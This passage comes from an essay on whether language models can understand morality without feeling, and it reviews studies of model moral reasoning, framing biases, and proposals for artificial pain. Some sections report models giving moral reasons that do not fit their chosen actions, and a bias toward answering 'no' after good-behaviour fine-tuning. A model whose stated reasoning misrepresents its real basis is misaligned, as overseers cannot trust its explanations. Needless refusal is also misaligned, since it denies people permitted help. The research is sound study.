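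Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, tested newer models on MoReBench, a collection of dilemmas. For each dilemma, a philosopher had written a marking scheme listing the points a good answer should make. Strong models scored only about 60 to 75 per cent when they discussed the dilemmas. Zhu and Lazar instead asked models to write the marking schemes. In a sample of 100 dilemmas, the schemes by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 84, 88 and 89 per cent of what the philosophers had included.

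They also counted the points that only the philosophers or only the models had made, using eleven models and 100 dilemmas in which the philosophers seemed to have most to add. On harm, benefit and other consequences, the philosophers alone made 917 points and the models alone made 878. Humiliation or shame came up 47 times in the models' schemes alone and 4 times in the philosophers' alone. If a lack of feeling led models to overlook what it is like to be a victim, one would expect the philosophers to have raised humiliation and shame more often than the models did.

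However, other language models did the matching and counting, and they may favour points phrased as a model would phrase them. Writing the marking schemes also seems fairly easy. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, scored only 54 per cent when it discussed the dilemmas, but its schemes still covered 81 per cent of the philosophers' content. Writing a scheme may mainly require knowing what people usually mention in such cases, which a model can learn well by reading a great deal.

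### Whether the reasons do any work

A model could know which considerations people mention without basing its verdicts on them. Julia Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem in their plan for testing moral competence (*Nature*, 2026). *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) explains that nothing in a language model's design guarantees that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning given in the answer. Many tests cannot detect the difference. According to *Position* (2026), most check whether a model's answers match human values, and few check whether it applies moral principles correctly. A model could pass the first kind of test by knowing what other people consider wrong, as a prisoner could pass Aharoni's.

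*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) gives some evidence that this happens. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg sorted people's moral reasons into six stages, from fear of punishment up to universal principles. Most adults argue at the middle stages. The thirteen language models tested in the paper nearly always used the language of the top two, regardless of their size, and some gave reasons that did not fit the action they chose.

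Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 and found that the models' verdicts could depend on how a question was put. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, a news report on the study, people chose to help others about half the time, whether helping meant acting or carrying on as before. The models also chose to help about half the time when it meant acting, but over 99 per cent of the time when it meant carrying on as before. A roommate in trouble needs help just as much whether you have to leave a meeting to give it or are already sitting beside her, so the models' answers must have depended on something besides her need.

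The models also tended to answer "no". When the researchers asked about an action and then about not doing it, people's answers favoured one word by 4.6 percentage points, while the models' bias was 9.8 to 33.7 points. Someone who asked whether it was wrong to leave a dog with a neighbour, and then whether it was wrong not to, might get "no" both times.

These are failures of moral reasoning, but they don't look like the mistakes of someone who has never suffered. Cheung and colleagues trace them to the training that turns a model into a polite chatbot. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models similarly tend to answer "no", whether "no" means agreement or disagreement. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that answers could change when they relabelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)", an error that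 suffering would not teach anyone to avoid.

Models can even make mistakes that seem to come from feelings. Zhu and Lazar mention a 2026 study by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases. *A moral Turing test* tested two versions of GPT-3.5 on well-known dilemmas. People are more willing to divert a trolley towards one man than to push him in front of it, and a common explanation is that the thought of pushing him upsets them. The models' answers followed the same pattern. If the models felt nothing, they must have learned this pattern from what people write. So a model that gives a humane verdict may be repeating the effect of other people's feelings, without sharing those feelings or having worked the verdict out.

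*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) proposes looking for real reasoning by changing details that should not matter and seeing whether a model still picks out the same moral features. People would sometimes fail this test too. Students in Xiao's experiments judged the Heinz dilemma differently after a minute or two in cold water, and people sometimes sincerely give reasons that were not their real ones. It would be unfair to conclude that models understand nothing because they make similar mistakes.

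Some writers think no such test could settle the matter. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that if we reserve the term "moral competence" for agents who can be motivated and responsible and have concern for others, current models lack it. That may be a sensible way to use the term, but defining competence to include concern cannot show that a reasoner without concern is ignorant of anything.

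### What models learn about sensation

A model may understand some aspects of pain better than others without this showing in its moral advice. Qihui Xu and colleagues (2025) compared human and model ratings of about 4,400 words. The human ratings came from two earlier projects, in which thousands of people rated words on features such as how pleasant their meanings are and how much they involve touch, smell, sensations inside the body, or movements of the hands or mouth. The models' ratings were closest to people's on features that do not belong to any one sense, such as pleasantness, less close on sensory features, and least close on movement. Models that had also learned from pictures did better on the visual features.

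A model may therefore represent very accurately how awful migraines are, but less accurately how they differ from toothache. That weakness would matter in neurology but perhaps not much in moral philosophy, because cases of asymbolia suggest that the sensory part of pain is not what makes it bad. The models gave accurate ratings of something close to unpleasantness.

Rating words for pleasantness is like arranging colour names on a wheel, which people born blind can do. A model that puts "agony" near the bottom and "picnic" near the top has the order right, but on Hewitt's view it would still not know what the scale measures. Ratings of single words also don't show whether a model could tell a hospital which of two painful conditions is worse. To do that, it would need to compare many patients' accounts of both, a task it is fairly well suited to.

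### Moral agents defined without feeling

Two philosophical papers from 2026 discuss what a future system would need to be a moral agent, and neither includes feeling among the basic requirements. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, says that an AI would have an ethics of its own if it could work out moral principles for itself, intend to act on them, and revise them when it found inconsistencies. Lu defines these three capacities by what the system can do, so the definition does not mention consciousness. Lu leaves open whether a fully responsible moral agent must be conscious.

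Lu denies that current language models reason morally, arguing that they only predict the next piece of text and cannot work out which principles they ought to follow. But predicting text might involve reasoning, just as the firing of neurons does in people. And if Lu's standard requires people to work out their principles for themselves, many would fail it too, since most people learn their principles from their parents and later change a few.

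Lu compares an AI with its own ethics to AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The chess computer Deep Blue relied on rules people gave it, but AlphaGo and its successors found strategies that professionals then studied and copied. Lu thinks that if a system's moral judgements were similarly original, and people could learn from them, it would be fair to say the system was reasoning.

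AlphaGo's successors could improve by playing against themselves because the rules of Go determine who has won. A system has no comparable way to check whether it has found the truth about cruelty. Sinhababu would say that people have a starting point because they can feel that pain is bad. A system without feelings would have to start from what people have told it, or from something like Kant's test. Lu's comparison therefore better explains how a machine might extend moral knowledge than how it could first acquire it.

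In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) start from John Rawls's view that anyone with two capacities counts as a person. One is a sense of justice, roughly the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them. The other is the ability to form, revise and pursue a conception of a good life. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that an AI could have both without being sentient, and would then be a person to whom others owed justice. They do not think that current systems have these capacities, or that future ones will develop them unless someone designs them to.

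Their main concern is how we should treat such a system. But a sense of justice includes understanding justice, so if they are right, a being that had never felt anything could understand an important part of morality. This is plausible partly because Rawls measured how well off people are by things like rights, opportunities and income, rather than by how they feel. A reasoner without feeling could compare these as well as anyone.

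Amartya Sen objected that this leaves too much out, since a disabled person may need more money than others to live equally well. Chronic pain raises a similar problem. An artificial citizen voting on whether to fund a pain clinic would have to see why someone with a good salary and all her rights might still be badly off. Patients could explain this to it. Rawls's definition of a person does not settle whether it would then fully understand, which is the question raised by the narrow version of the understanding claim.

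### Machines that could be hurt

Some scientists think machines will need something like pain to become moral. In 2019 the roboticist Minoru Asada proposed giving robots a nervous system for pain. He thinks a robot that felt pain could learn to recognise it in others, and so develop empathy and eventually morality. In the same year Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio suggested making robots from soft materials, with sensors to track the robots' own condition, so that the robots would have something to lose. Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues (2023), including Man and Damasio, warn that a machine able to work out what people feel without sharing any of it would resemble a psychopath. They recommend making machines vulnerable to harm.

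These proposals are mainly about motivation. Yoshida and Man (2024) tested a related idea with simple simulated agents that had to keep themselves in good condition. Agents that could only observe a partner's condition did not learn to help. Agents learned to help only when their partner's bad condition made their own worse, which gave them an incentive to help, much as Ann can end her own distress by helping Bob. The agents that only observed also had the information that their partner was in trouble, but they lacked this incentive. We can explain these results without supposing that any of the agents felt anything or knew that helping was right.

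Artificial pain would have to feel bad to give a robot what the physician lacks. If it is just a signal that makes the robot pull its arm away, the robot has learned nothing about pain that it could not have read. If it does feel bad, the engineers have created suffering. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2021) thinks this risk is serious enough to justify a ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. The harm could outweigh the benefit of a kinder machine, because its owners could copy the software a million times and each copy could suffer.

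It would also be hard to tell whether the experiment had worked. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, researchers and the public both gave a median chance of only 60 per cent that we could recognise subjective experience in an AI that had it. Among the public, 41 per cent agreed that developers should never build such an AI, compared with 17 per cent of researchers. Both groups were divided on whether an AI with feelings would treat humanity better. The doctors who operated on newborns without anaesthetic had felt pain themselves, so there is little reason to expect that feeling pain would reliably make a robot kind.

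### Results that would count

A more useful experiment would test whether a model can recognise a kind of suffering it has not read about. Developers could remove every account of akathisia, a drug-induced restlessness, from a model's training text. They could then show the model a nurse's notes about a patient who paces all night, cannot sit through a meal and begs to stop his tablets. The model might conclude that he was suffering although nothing hurt, and explain why dismissing his complaint would be wrong. If it still did this when irrelevant details changed, and did the same with other unfamiliar kinds of suffering, that would be strong evidence against the understanding claim, provided the model felt nothing.

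The test should also include people who have never had akathisia or heard of it. Even doctors often miss the condition, so if a model missed it too, that would not show that the model lacks something people get from feeling.

The understanding claim would gain support if models became excellent at questions about promises, fairness and rights but kept misjudging how bad things feel to people. Humans would also have to avoid these mistakes, including humans who had not suffered in that particular way. Current research does not show this pattern. The clearest failures concern the wording of questions, and models mention humiliation more readily than the philosophers did. But these studies were not designed to compare questions about suffering with other moral questions, so the pattern could exist unnoticed.

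A more ambitious experiment would remove all mention of pleasant and unpleasant experiences from a model's training text and test whether the model still concluded that suffering is bad. This is probably impossible, because almost everything people write assumes that some things are pleasant and others unpleasant. Even recipes include warnings not to burn the onions. The remaining text would contain so little about human life that a model's failure to conclude that suffering is bad would prove hardly anything.
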